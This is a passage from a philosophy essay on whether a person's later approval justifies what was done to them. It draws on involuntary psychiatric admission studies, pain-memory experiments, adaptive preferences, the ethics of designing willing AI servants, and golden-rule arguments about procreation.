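A defender of commitment could say that patients who still object are still ill, and would approve if they were informed. This may be true of some of them. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought the admission had been wholly necessary or an act of care. They said they had been angry, stressed or entirely well, rather than psychotic. The interviewer then read their charts and talked to them again about how others had described them. The sample is very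 small, and a psychiatrist might reasonably suspect that some of the patients did not understand how ill they had been.

But it is easy to apply this suspicion in only one direction. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, found that patients with good insight into their illness were more likely to be pleased about their admission, and those with poor insight were more likely to be angry. This is weaker evidence that informed people approve than it seems, because the insight scale also recorded whether patients recognised that they had needed hospital. A patient who disagreed with her doctors about that would tend to score as having less insight. If doctors treat every objection as a symptom and every thank-you as a sign of recovery, no patient's answer can count against them.

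Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that doctors make mistakes and that some patients who denied needing hospital may have been right, but had no way to tell which ones. A theorist who claims that a patient who still objects would approve if she were informed has to name the fact she has missed. It can't just be that she needed to be admitted, because she disputes that.

### Needing the treatment and approving of it

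When the South African patients left hospital, two thirds recognised that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it. The American patients showed a similar gap. Many changed their minds about needing hospital, but on average they reported as much coercion and unfair treatment as they had on admission. Gardner and colleagues asked about coercion and fairness partly to check whether patients were saying they had needed hospital only because their mood had improved. If so, one would expect them to remember everything else more warmly too, and they didn't. The researchers concluded that "thank you" was a somewhat misleading name for the theory.

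*Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that many participants with severe eating disorders accepted in retrospect that they had needed inpatient or involuntary care, particularly to improve their nutrition, but viewed it negatively overall. These attitudes are compatible, since a patient can believe both that the feeding tube saved her life and that the staff who inserted it treated her with contempt.

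How staff behave may even affect whether patients approve of the admission itself. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, reanalysed data from ten of the countries in the European study. At three months, 57.7% of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for symptom severity. Being shut in a room alone or physically restrained made no significant difference. The study cannot establish that forced medication caused the disapproval, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that Ada might accept the vaccine and still object to the lie.

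The best-known patient to hold both attitudes is Dax Cowart. In 1973, when he was twenty-five, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned about two thirds of Cowart's body. For months he asked his doctors to stop treating him and let him die, and a psychiatrist who examined him found him competent to make that decision. The doctors continued the treatment, which included repeated baths in a disinfectant tank that he found excruciating. He survived, blind and with badly damaged hands, and eventually became a lawyer, married, and said that he was happy. He also maintained that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. He said that even knowing how well his life could turn out, he would want the choice to be his and would not want anyone to force that pain on him again.

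An S+ who judged only the result would not object, since Cowart valued the life his doctors gave him. If S+ judges the act, as seemed right earlier, his doctors wronged him. Cowart had the information that people usually say a refusing patient lacks, because he had lived the later life and could report that it was good. He also knew better than his doctors what the tank was like. It is hard to identify anything he failed to appreciate, and if his memory of the pain had faded, that would presumably have made him more forgiving.

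Another burn patient with the same injuries might thank the doctors wholeheartedly. The endorsement theorist can say that the doctors wronged Cowart but not the other patient, which seems an attractive feature of her view. Doctors would then need to know which kind of patient they have, but Cowart's doctors could have found out by listening to him. Rawls's conditions would also have protected Cowart, and sooner, because his reason had not failed and so nobody would have needed to ask what he might say ten years later.

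### Gold bars from an aeroplane

In 1999, Seana Shiffrin designed a case in which the victim has even less to regret. A rich man, Wealthy, wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops gold bars, each worth $5 million, trying not to hit anybody. Most of the islanders are delighted, but a bar hits one of them, Unlucky, and breaks his arm.

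In Seana Shiffrin's example, Wealthy drops gold from a plane to people he has no way to contact, and a piece breaks Unlucky's arm. Unlucky keeps the gold. He admits that he is better off overall, and in a way he is glad that it happened. But he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had been able to ask, and he thinks it would have been reasonable to hesitate. Shiffrin argues that Wealthy has wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for the arm. Her argument concerns whether parents can harm a child by creating her, even if the child is glad to exist, but the example is also relevant to other cases in which people are glad afterwards about what was done to them.

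Shiffrin contrasts Wealthy with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm because that is the only way to save him from something worse. Few people think the rescuer owes compensation. Both victims end up with a broken arm and are better off overall, so the overall benefit does not explain why only one has a complaint. Shiffrin's explanation is that it can be permissible to harm someone without his consent to prevent a greater harm, but not to give him something he could easily do without. Psychiatrists and Ada's father are trying to prevent harm, which may be why people find it natural to excuse them. A psychiatrist who detained a healthy man for a month to make him a better novelist would be much more like Wealthy, even if it worked.

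An endorsement account can agree with Shiffrin, provided that Unlucky's informed version judges what Wealthy did rather than how things turned out. Ada's vaccination left open whether an informed version should know the outcome or only the odds, and the other islanders bear on that question. Wealthy exposed all of them to the same risk, since any of the bars could have landed on somebody's head. If informed versions know the outcome, only Unlucky's is likely to object, which would mean that Wealthy wronged Unlucky but not the others, although he treated them all alike. If informed versions know only what Wealthy knew, they may all object, or none may, depending on how they feel about a small risk of death and a large chance of $5 million.

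The second option seems better. Someone who drives home drunk past a row of pedestrians without hitting any of them has treated them all badly, whether or not they are relieved afterwards. But the second option removes much of the reason for asking people later, because an actual later self differs from an earlier one partly in knowing how things turned out.

### Preferring more pain

A person can also be wrong in hindsight about what happened to her. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, recruited 32 male students and gave each of them two painful experiences:

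- In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed by about one degree. This was still unpleasant, but for most of the students less so.

To rule out other explanations for the result, the researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand went first, and they did not tell the students that the trials would differ. During each trial the student turned a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the averages were almost the same, 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial, discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points.

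The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so anybody trying to minimise their pain would choose the short one. But 22 of the 32 students chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 who had felt a clear drop in discomfort at its end. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, in case it was drawing attention to the final moments, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

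Kahneman and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people tend to judge a remembered episode by its worst moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Most of the students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average, they judged correctly which trial had been longer, but they did not use that information. One student, after comparing the two durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

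Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether the effect also appears in a hospital. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. The doctors opened an envelope with the instruction only at the last stage of the procedure, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. The patients never learned which group they were in.

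The patients in the extended group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and about the same pain at the worst moment. They remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-centimetre scale). Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the other group. That difference could easily have been chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

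The effect in the clinic was small, and in practice the longer procedure lasted only about a minute more on average. Patients' later ratings correlated fairly well (0.56) with the average pain they had reported during the procedure, better than with either the worst pain or the final pain. Their correlation with the procedure's length was only 0.10. People seem reasonably good at recalling how intensely something hurt but poor at accounting for how long it lasted, at least over minutes. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to matter more when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect.

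Later approval can also rest on someone else's memory. In *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients*, one patient says that a forced admission was necessary because they were "apparently" too confused to stay at home. The patient asks, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The patient was sincerely pleased with the help, and everyone may have been right about the admission. But if the patient approves because the doctors say the admission was necessary, the approval isn't independent evidence that the doctors were right.

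### Correcting a memory

Suppose the experimenters had held the students' hands in the water by force. If the degree of the wrong depended on how the students actually looked back on it, most would have been wronged less in the long trial than in the short one. After holding a student's hand under for a minute, an experimenter could lessen the wrong by holding it there for another half a minute while warming the water slightly. That is absurd, and it seems decisive against any version of the account that treats actual hindsight as final.

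A version that appeals to informed hindsight does better, but only if the informed student uses what he knows. Most of the students already knew that one trial lasted longer, so telling them this isn't enough. The informed student might go through both trials second by second and ask at the one-minute mark whether he would like a towel. Kahneman and colleagues believe that hardly anyone would turn the towel down. This requires some improvement in the student's reasoning as well as his knowledge, but Sobel's defence of idealisation allows that improvement because it gives the student an accurate picture of the two options.

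The endorsement theorist can call the student's choice mistaken without assuming that less pain is always better, because a student who would take the towel and also chooses the long trial has inconsistent preferences. One might otherwise suspect that the correction relies on a rival theory, in which the choice is mistaken because the long trial contained more pain, and the informed student merely adds up the pain. If a student goes through both trials second by second and still prefers the long one, because he minds being released abruptly from something painful and finds it easier to bear if it tapers off, the endorsement theorist should accept that preference. Nothing in the students' own comments suggests that any of them had such a reason.

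Kahneman and colleagues raise a harder question about doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to remember a procedure more fondly. Yet patients who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one again, and we usually trust people who have tried both options over people who have only read a description. If the correction is right, the patients who have tried both are not better informed in the relevant way, because they are relying on a faulty summary of their experience. An informed version of a colonoscopy patient might still accept the extra minute, and object only to not having been told about it. Her reason would be different, since she knows that a less unpleasant memory could bring her back for the test that finds a tumour.

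Later approval can still be useful evidence. When a patient who has recovered says that she was terrified of the nurses because she thought they were poisoning her, and that she is relieved they didn't let her leave, her account is evidence of why she refused, which nobody could be sure of at the time. Her approval is stronger evidence if she can give her own reasons and would have felt free to say the opposite. A number on a scale from someone who wants to go home is weaker evidence.

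The neglect of duration matters most for a being harmmed mainly by how long its condition lasts. A hen in a battery cage may never suffer a moment as bad as a broken arm. The cage is wrong largely because she is in it all day, for more than a year. If we gave her only language and a memory like the students', she would tell us about her worst day and her last one, and might leave out most of the year.

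## Approval produced by the treatment itself

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a supposedly true story from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini circus family explained on Paris television why good young clowns had become so rare. He said that when he was a child his father, bless him, had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of doing this.

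The clown remembers what happened to him, and he seems to approve of the act as well as the career that followed. But he judges it with a clown's values, which he has largely because of what his father did. With sound legs he might have become a baker and thought the whole idea monstrous. His case shows why it is circular to justify a treatment by the approval it produces:

1. Suppose that breaking the boy's legs was acceptable because the man he became approves of it.
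2. He approves because he values clowning above almost everything else.
3. He values clowning that much because his father broke his legs and raised him to be a clown.
4. So his approval can justify the injury only if it was acceptable to give him those values in that way.
5. If we ask him whether it was, he will consult the same values.
6. So we need some test of the shaping other than his approval.

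Giving the clown more information doesn't help much. On Sobel's defence of idealisation, an informed version of him would know exactly what a baker's life is like, but he would still compare the two lives as someone who loves clowning.

Howard presents the objection as an exchange with a psychiatrist who, as in Rawls's conversion example, changes a patient's beliefs against her will. Asked why he may do this, the psychiatrist says that she will be glad. Asked why she will be glad, he says that it is because he will have done it. His second answer explains her gladness but doesn't justify the treatment. But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly, since all our values have causes and the patient may be able to defend her new ones with reasons that don't mention the treatment. A girl who hated her piano lessons may love playing at twenty *because* of the lessons, and her gratitude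 still seems to count for something. Gratitude alone, however, doesn't distinguish the piano teacher from the clown's father.

### Loving what resulted

This problem can arise even when the later judge isn't confused or damaged. Harman (2009) opens *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and this seemed an excellent reason to think she should work.

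She then imagines parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. If they refuse, Stevie will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose character and friendships owe a great deal to his deafness. His parents will love the man he has become and won't wish he were someone very different. So they will be glad they refused, but Harman denies that they should therefore refuse.

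The reasoning seems to rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Roughly, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't be worse informed or a worse judge of value by then, you should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same while the believer learns more, so it makes sense to defer to a better-informed later self as you would to an expert.

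Harman argues that preferences don't work like this, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love. When Stevie is twenty, his parents love a particular deaf man as he is, but when he is a baby they don't yet love him as that man, so they lack the reason that will later make their preference sensible. The same can be true of one's own life. Someone who comes out of a terrible year with a character she values may reasonably not wish the year away, but it would have been unreasonable to hope for such a year in advance.

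Asking which choice would leave the person more glad doesn't help, because the worse choice can produce the stronger gladness. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but if Mary had one, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad to have been prudent.

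Harman assumes that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard and many Deaf people reject. But her case against Reflection for Desires requires only the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer refusing the implant. Howard agrees that the argument for refusing is bad, and points out that parents who choose the implant can make the same argument for their choice.

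Harman thinks later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was right, but doesn't make it right. If working on a paper is someone's better option, that explains both why she should do it and why she would later be glad she did. Gladness stops being a good sign when it comes from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman's view fits an endorsement account that treats the verdict as evidence of moral considerability much better than one that treats the verdict as its ground.

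R. Jay Wallace reached a related but gloomier conclusion in *The View from Here* (2013). He argued that deep attachment to a person or project commits us to affirming what that person or project depended on, including wrongs. One of his cases is Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. If the paintings succeed and give his life its meaning, he can't wholeheartedly wish he had stayed, even though he may have had no justification for leaving.

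A victim can be in Gauguin's position too. A woman who met her husband in a refugee camp may be unable to wish that soldiers had never burned her village, but it would be grotesque for the soldiers to cite her marriage in their defence. Endorsement theorists can handle this case if they are careful about what counts as an objection, because an informed version of the woman can affirm the life she has and still object to what the soldiers did. It is less clear what theorists should say if the treatment has also changed what the victim is disposed to object to.

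### Adapting to what is left

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which people form without noticing, in response to having fewer options. He illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished them from the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get.

Howard applies this idea to the clown because it locates the fault in how a preference arises, so the argument works even if the clown's father denies that walking comically is worse than walking normally. The father still has to admit that breaking his son's legs will close off many other lives, since that is his purpose in doing it. He therefore can't tell in advance whether his son's eventual blessing will express a love of clowning or a way of coping with having little else he can do, so the blessing can't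 justify breaking his legs. Howard thinks Stevie's mother is in a different position because she can reasonably deny that deafness significantly narrows the range of worthwhile lives open to her son, particularly as many of the obstacles he will face come from how other people treat the deaf.

This explains why we should distrust the clown's approval, but it may also lead us to distrust approval that seems good. A boy who practises gymnastics for six hours a day from the age of five also loses many options, and may be grateful at twenty. If what his parents did is less bad than what the clown's father did, that could be because broken legs hurt. But Howard suggests replacing the violence with a medical procedure, and the clown's father still seems to have wronged him. We then need some view about which options matter and how much, and we can't get it from the son's gratitude.

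Serene Khader explicitly offers such a view in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and she would probably give it up after scrutinising it in better conditions. If a woman goes hungry because she believes that the men of her household should eat first, Khader's account lets an aid worker question that belief without treating her as incapable of choosing.

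Khader's account avoids the circle by relying on a standard, flourishing, that doesn't come from the woman's verdict. The third condition looks like an endorsement test because it concerns what she would come to want under better conditions. But those conditions would shape her too, and we need the idea of flourishing to say that they are better.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Feinberg looked for a standard that parents could use. He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to exercise them. A baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk there later. On this view, we can condemn the clown's father without knowing whether the clown approves of what he did. Feinberg extended the idea to education, where parents can close off a child's choices less visibly.

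He also saw a circularity here. Parents are supposed to protect the interests of the adult their child will become, but those interests depend partly on how they raise her. He answered that a child has a temperament and some aptitudes from the beginning and takes a growing part in shaping herself, so her parents can respond to what is already there. This advice is useful to the parents of a girl who hates sitting still and loves taking clocks apart. In the case of the daughter raised in a strict religious order, it means asking whether her own inclinations had any chance to show and whether she could realistically leave.

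But no upbringing leaves everything open, and people disagree about how much openness is good for a child. The daughter may grow up to think that too much choice makes children unhappy. If she still had a right to an open future, that right can't depend on her endorsement. Presumably it rests on the value of choosing one's own life.

### Made to be willing

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large cow-like animal comes to the table and recommends parts of its body to the diners. Unlike the clown and the daughter, who began with some inclinations of their own, this animal was bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so clearly. One diner, Arthur Dent, is horrified. Another replies that this is surely better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

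The answer is good because it is hard to say on whose behalf Arthur objects. The breeders never overrode an earlier animal's wish to live. On the two-part schema, the animal is morally considerable because it has a stance on how others treat it. But nobody wrongs it by eating it, because it understands what will happen and approves. A clever enough designer could then fill the world with beings that matter morally, and nobody would wrong them by using them as the designer intended.

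Steve Petersen argues in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2011) that it can be permissible to build robots that love doing our chores, even if the robots are persons. He reasons that a robot that enjoys folding shirts is doing what it wants, and that humans don't choose where their desires come from either. He also mentions Labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving.

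Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied in 2020 that anyone who designs an AI with the moral status of a human should give it self-respect that fits that status, along with some freedom to explore other values. A being that would cheerfully die to satisfy a trivial human wish lacks this self-respect. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) agrees, but notes that this objection doesn't cover every willing servant, because most chores don't require the servant to die.

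Bales therefore considers servants that are as well off as possible. They are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. But all their desires have always been related to serving, so their makers did not overwrite any others. Bales gives two arguments that the makers still impair the servants' autonomy.

One reason is that the servant's wishes all derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human is hungry. Bales compares it with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, even she has some wishes of her own.

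The other reason concerns how the servant came to want it. Bales borrows a case from Alfred Mele, in which Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is a more relaxed one. Their dean hypnotises Beth until she is Ann's psychological twin. The two now have much the same values, but only Ann's seem to be her own. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history. Makers who choose a being's desires so that it will suit them disrespect its agency, much as the dean disrespects Beth's.

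On this view, some design is unobjectionable. Bales suspects that a maker could choose a being's goals for the sake of its flourishing and leave it considerable freedom to decide how to pursue them. He also thinks labradors are a poor comparison, since they have many desires that have nothing to do with us and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough. He concludes that we have a strong reason not to create willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh it. He leaves aside how we should treat those that already exist.

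The argument from history seems the stronger of the two. Bales allows that a robot might love laundry without caring whether anyone wants clean shirts. Such a robot isn't deferring to anybody, so the argument from deference doesn't apply to it, but its makers still chose its desires to suit themselves. If we explained all this to the robot, it would presumably say it was delighted with its makers' choice. Anyone who still thinks its makers wronged it has to deny that its informed verdict settles the matter.

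In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but that consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect AIs, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. They also worry that a market for compliance could lead one unusually compliant AI to copy itself until there was an enormous exploited underclass.

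They don't consider it generally wrong to give AIs particular motivations, and they say that any AI able to assess its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They would also avoid making minds that will probably be miserable, even ones that would be glad to have been made, partly to guard against "engineered consent to misery". This experience-based check on approval would rule out a servant designed to suffer gladly, but not the happy servants Bales describes.

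### A pill in the tea

Unlike Adams's animal, the person in a case imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson has an earlier self that we could consult. Arneson supposed that he was devoted to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and that someone offered him a pill that would replace these attachments with desires much easier to satisfy.

Suppose Nora repairs violins and loves her husband, Tom. Her brother offers her a pill that will make her indifferent to her work and to Tom, and give her a passion for television. She would be happier on the whole, and more of her desires would be satisfied. She understands this and refuses, so he dissolves the pill in her tea. Nora leaves Tom, sells her tools and watches television contentedly for forty years. She knows what her brother did and remembers what it was like to love Tom. She is glad he did it and would refuse an antidote.

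Under the schema, we decide whether Nora's brother wronged her by consulting her informed version, as if there were only one. But an informed version of the Nora who refused the pill objects strongly, while an informed version of the Nora on the sofa approves. They have the same facts, so more information won't resolve their disagreement.

Counting how long each attitude lasts can't be right, because it would give her brother a better case if he gave her the pill ten years earlier, when she would have ten more years to approve and ten fewer to love Tom. Most of us would side with the Nora who refused. She had attachments that the pill destroyed. If her brother had thrown the pill away, the longing for television would never have existed, so it could not have gone unsatisfied. Some philosophers hold more generally that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but no reason to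 create new preferences in order to satisfy them.

### Ways out of the circle

This suggests that S+ should judge a treatment by the values S had before it. The rule gives the right answer about Nora and about the patient in Rawls's conversion example. It works less well when change is a normal part of life. A seventeen-year-old who doesn't care how well she will hear in middle age should still wear earplugs at concerts, apparently because she will care later. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that our future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. The rule is also hard to apply to newborns, who have few values by which to judge an upbringing, and to designed servants, who had no values before they were designed.

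The rule also has trouble with the antidote. Suppose Tom slips it into Nora's tea when she doesn't want it. By the values she has before this second change, he wrongs her as badly as her brother did. Perhaps he does wrong her, but most people would see a difference between the two men. We could explain the difference by giving Nora's old values a special claim, because she acquired them by living with Tom and working on violins, while her new ones came from a pill. That explanation requires a view about how people ought to acquire their values, which is the independent test we were trying to do without. Appealing to what Nora would want if nobody interfered doesn't help either. If she were about to swallow the pill by mistake, thinking it was a mint, she would end up glad if nobody interfered, so this test would give a friend who saw her no reason to warn her.

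A second proposal is to ignore approval that depends on the treatment. The rule should exclude only approval that rests on values the treatment produced. If the measles vaccine saves Ada's life, she can approve of it at thirty only because she was vaccinated, but the vaccine didn't give her the wish to be alive. The rule does exclude the clown's approval and Nora's contentment, but it also excludes the pianist's gratitude and that of anyone who loves books because her parents made her learn to read. To justify the lessons, her parents would have to appeal to something she already had, such as her curiosity, and a young enough child may have very little they could appeal to.

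Harman doubts that the real fault in this sort of reasoning is that the preference depends on the choice. Some experiences might be so awful that a person would reasonably regret going through them even though it was the right choice. She would then prefer to have refused whether or not she did. Her preference wouldn't depend on her choice, but it would still mislead her about what to do. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. If they do, approval can be independent of an act and still fail to justify it.

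Perhaps approval should count only if it would survive learning where it came from. This would rule out the approval of a woman who is grateful to her sect because she believes she joined it freely, and who would be furious to discover that its leaders had drugged her. It wouldn't rule out approval that never relied on a mistake. The clown knows who broke his legs, Nora knows about the tea, and a willing servant could read its own design documents and be pleased with them, because a treatment can also shape how someone feels about being shaped. We could ask people to judge the treatment using only values that it didn't give them, but that takes us back to the second proposal.

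Howard's own solution is to ask what the person would think of each available option. Roughly, a parent's choice is justified if the child would reasonably be glad of it *and* would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The clown's case fails the second condition, since a boy with sound legs wouldn't regret them, but comparing the options still counts against his father breaking them. The boy's approval would be suspect if his legs were broken, whereas he will be glad if they aren't and there is no reason to distrust that gladness, so his father should not break them.

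Howard admits that the comparison often doesn't settle the choice. Stevie will be reasonably glad whichever choice his mother makes, so she has to decide on other grounds. Similarly, Nora approves of her life with the pill and would have approved of her life without it. We can break the tie by discounting the approval that the pill produced, but then we would be deciding the case by that discount rather than by the comparison.

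Howard's comparison can also give a definite answer that nobody should trust, if an earlier treatment has already fixed how the person will react to each option. Imagine a servant whose owner has conditioned it to love working and to feel wretched whenever it is idle. If he makes the servant work, it will be glad, and if he gives it the day off, it will regret not working. To dismiss that regret as unreasonable, he would need a standard of reasonableness that he hadn't trained into the servant. Without one, he can repeat the comparison every day and always conclude that the servant should work.

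## Being glad to have been created

Most people are glad they were born, and some thank their parents for it. If a person's approval can justify how others treated her, it might also justify creating her. Perhaps her later approval could even be a reason to create her in the first place, in which case we would owe something to beings that don't exist yet and may never exist.

Creation is an extreme case of a treatment that shapes the values by which a person judges it. The clown had some inclinations before his father broke his legs, and Nora loved Tom before the pill. But a person has no values before her parents create her, so she can only judge her creation by values that came from it. If we ignored attitudes with this origin, we would have to ignore everybody's gladness at being alive. We would also have to ignore a child who spends a short life in agony and wishes she had never been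 born. Hardly anyone wants to ignore that child, so it seems better to consider both attitudes and ask what conclusions each can support.

### Hare's golden rule

Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, tried to settle the morality of abortion without first deciding whether a fetus is a person. If a law bans wheeled vehicles from a park, inspecting a pair of roller skates won't show whether it covers them. Somebody has to decide, and needs reasons for the decision. Hare thought the same was true of "person" and the fetus. What matters about a fetus, in his view, is that it will probably grow into someone like us. His argument runs as follows:

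1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. A change of tense makes no moral difference, so we should do to others as we wish that they *had* done to us.
3. It also makes no difference whether we wish that someone had done a thing or are glad that someone did it. So we should do to others what we are glad that others did to us.
4. We are glad that nobody terminated the pregnancy that led to our birth.
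5. So, other things being equal, we should not terminate a pregnancy that will lead to the birth of someone with a life like ours.

A life is "like ours" if it has the features that make us glad we were born. Hare thinks the argument applies even to people who aren't glad they were born, because they can still wish that, if they had been going to be glad, nobody would have aborted them.

Tooley had used his kittens to argue that the potential to become a person gives no right to life. Hare replies by imagining he discovered that he himself had grown from a kitten embryo, after a drug gave it a human mind and body. He would be just as glad that nobody had aborted the embryo, so he concludes that he should not abort another embryo that has been given the drug. He and Tooley have opposite intuitions about the case, and Hare takes this to show that such intuitions are worth little.

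### Contraception and the next child

When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers (2006) suggested that an abortion would have denied them a wonderful life, Thomas Pogge objected that abstinence or birth control would have done the same. Hare had accepted this point thirty years earlier. He was glad that his parents had sex without contraception and that they didn't abort him, so he derived both a duty to procreate and a duty not to abort. He thought it didn't matter that the sperm and egg start out in different places, since someone with a duty to open a door that needs two keys is not excused by having one key in the lock and the other in their pocket.

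Hare denies that everyone must therefore have as many children as possible, because the duties conflict. Suppose a couple will have either the child they are expecting or a later one. Hare extends the Golden Rule to such cases by asking what you would choose if you had to be everyone affected, one after another in random order. If rubella has damaged the fetus so badly that its life would be miserable, and the next child would be healthy, you would choose the abortion. You would have one turn with no life either way, but the abortion would make your other turn a happy life rather than a miserable one.

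The comparison usually favours the present fetus. Hare puts its chance of becoming a living child at about 80%, while the later child may never arrive, because the parents may separate or change their minds. If the later child's chance were 40%, a comparison of expected happiness would favour abortion only if the later child would be more than twice as happy as the present one. The mother's interests also count, and Hare expects them to decide most of the cases in which liberals approve of abortion.

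The same test limits the population, because even if people could produce adults by waving a wand, each additional person would eventually burden the others by more than she gained. Contraception is also still less serious than abortion on this view, partly because a single act of sex is much less likely than a fetus to lead to an adult, and partly because a couple who don't conceive now "may five minutes later".

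On this account, the fetus itself has very little standing. Hare says that abortion is wrong mainly because it stops a person from coming into existence, not because it wrongs the fetus. His concern is for the future adult, who has to be weighed against other possible future adults, so an abortion that makes way for a more promising pregnancy is easy to justify.

Hare's third step is also harder to accept when the argument is applied to conception. Suppose Rosa's parents met because a pickpocket stole her father's wallet and her mother lent him the fare home. Rosa may be glad about the theft, but she has no reason to steal wallets, not even a reason outweighed by the harm to the victims. The obvious explanation is that the thief did nothing *to* Rosa, because she didn't exist. But the same explanation would apply to her conception, since she didn't exist then either.

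### Wilbur's afternoon

Two more recent writers have used the golden rule to argue for creating people. In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) says he gives unusual importance to future generations, and to bringing people into existence, because he treats other people's preference for existing as he would treat his own. He acknowledges that appealing to the preferences of people who don't exist is problematic.

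In *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for the title's claim by imagining a man called Wilbur, who has temporary use of a machine that can create Carlsmith. Wilbur can first look through the life that would result. Creating Carlsmith would take a few tedious hours of adjusting instruments and filling in forms, and Wilbur would miss an afternoon walk to a nice café. Wilbur sees the friendships and the piles of autumn leaves, along with the pain and boredom, and decides to create him. If Carlsmith learned that he had been created this way, he would want to thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and he would gladly pay him.

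Carlsmith then imagines that he has the machine and can create a man called Michael, who will fall in love, suffer months of regret over a betrayal, hold his child, and die of cancer grateful for all of it. He finds that he isn't indifferent to whether Michael exists. Michael's life would mean as much to Michael as Carlsmith's does to Carlsmith, so Carlsmith has a reason to do for Michael what Wilbur did for him.

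Parents usually want a child without having a particular one in mind. The story removes this complication, because Wilbur knows exactly what he is choosing when he chooses Carlsmith. But gratitude is an awkward basis for an obligation, because people are often most grateful for things that nobody owed them. Carlsmith seems to recognise this. He claims to have a reason to create Michael, for Michael's sake, but leaves open whether he owes it to Michael or would wrong him by going for a walk instead.

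### Nobody to complain

If Carlsmith goes for a walk instead of creating Michael, nobody misses out on anything. There is also no informed version of Michael, because he never exists, whereas even the rock existed.

Hare anticipated this objection and found it suspicious. He says it would be strange if performing an act could make it impossible for the act to be wrong, and that this seems "too easy a way of avoiding crime". But declining to make a promise has this feature. If you never promise to help your neighbour move house, you can't break that promise, and nobody thinks you have unfairly escaped blame.

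Hare also imagines that radioactive pollution sterilises people. He argues that if it halved the next generation, we would have done badly by that generation, so it seems odd to say we would not have if the pollution had reduced it to nothing. However, halving a generation isn't obviously bad for the half that exists, unless they are lonely or overworked. If Hare means that it is bad for the missing half, he is assuming what he needs to prove.

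Now suppose Wilbur's machine shows him a girl who will live for four years in constant pain. Almost everyone thinks he must not create her, although few people would blame him for not creating someone happy. Philosophers call this combination of views the *procreation asymmetry*. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* states it this way: if someone's life would be bad for her, that alone gives us a strong moral reason not to create her, but if someone's life would be good for him, that alone gives us no moral reason to create him. Carlsmith quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for a closely related view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

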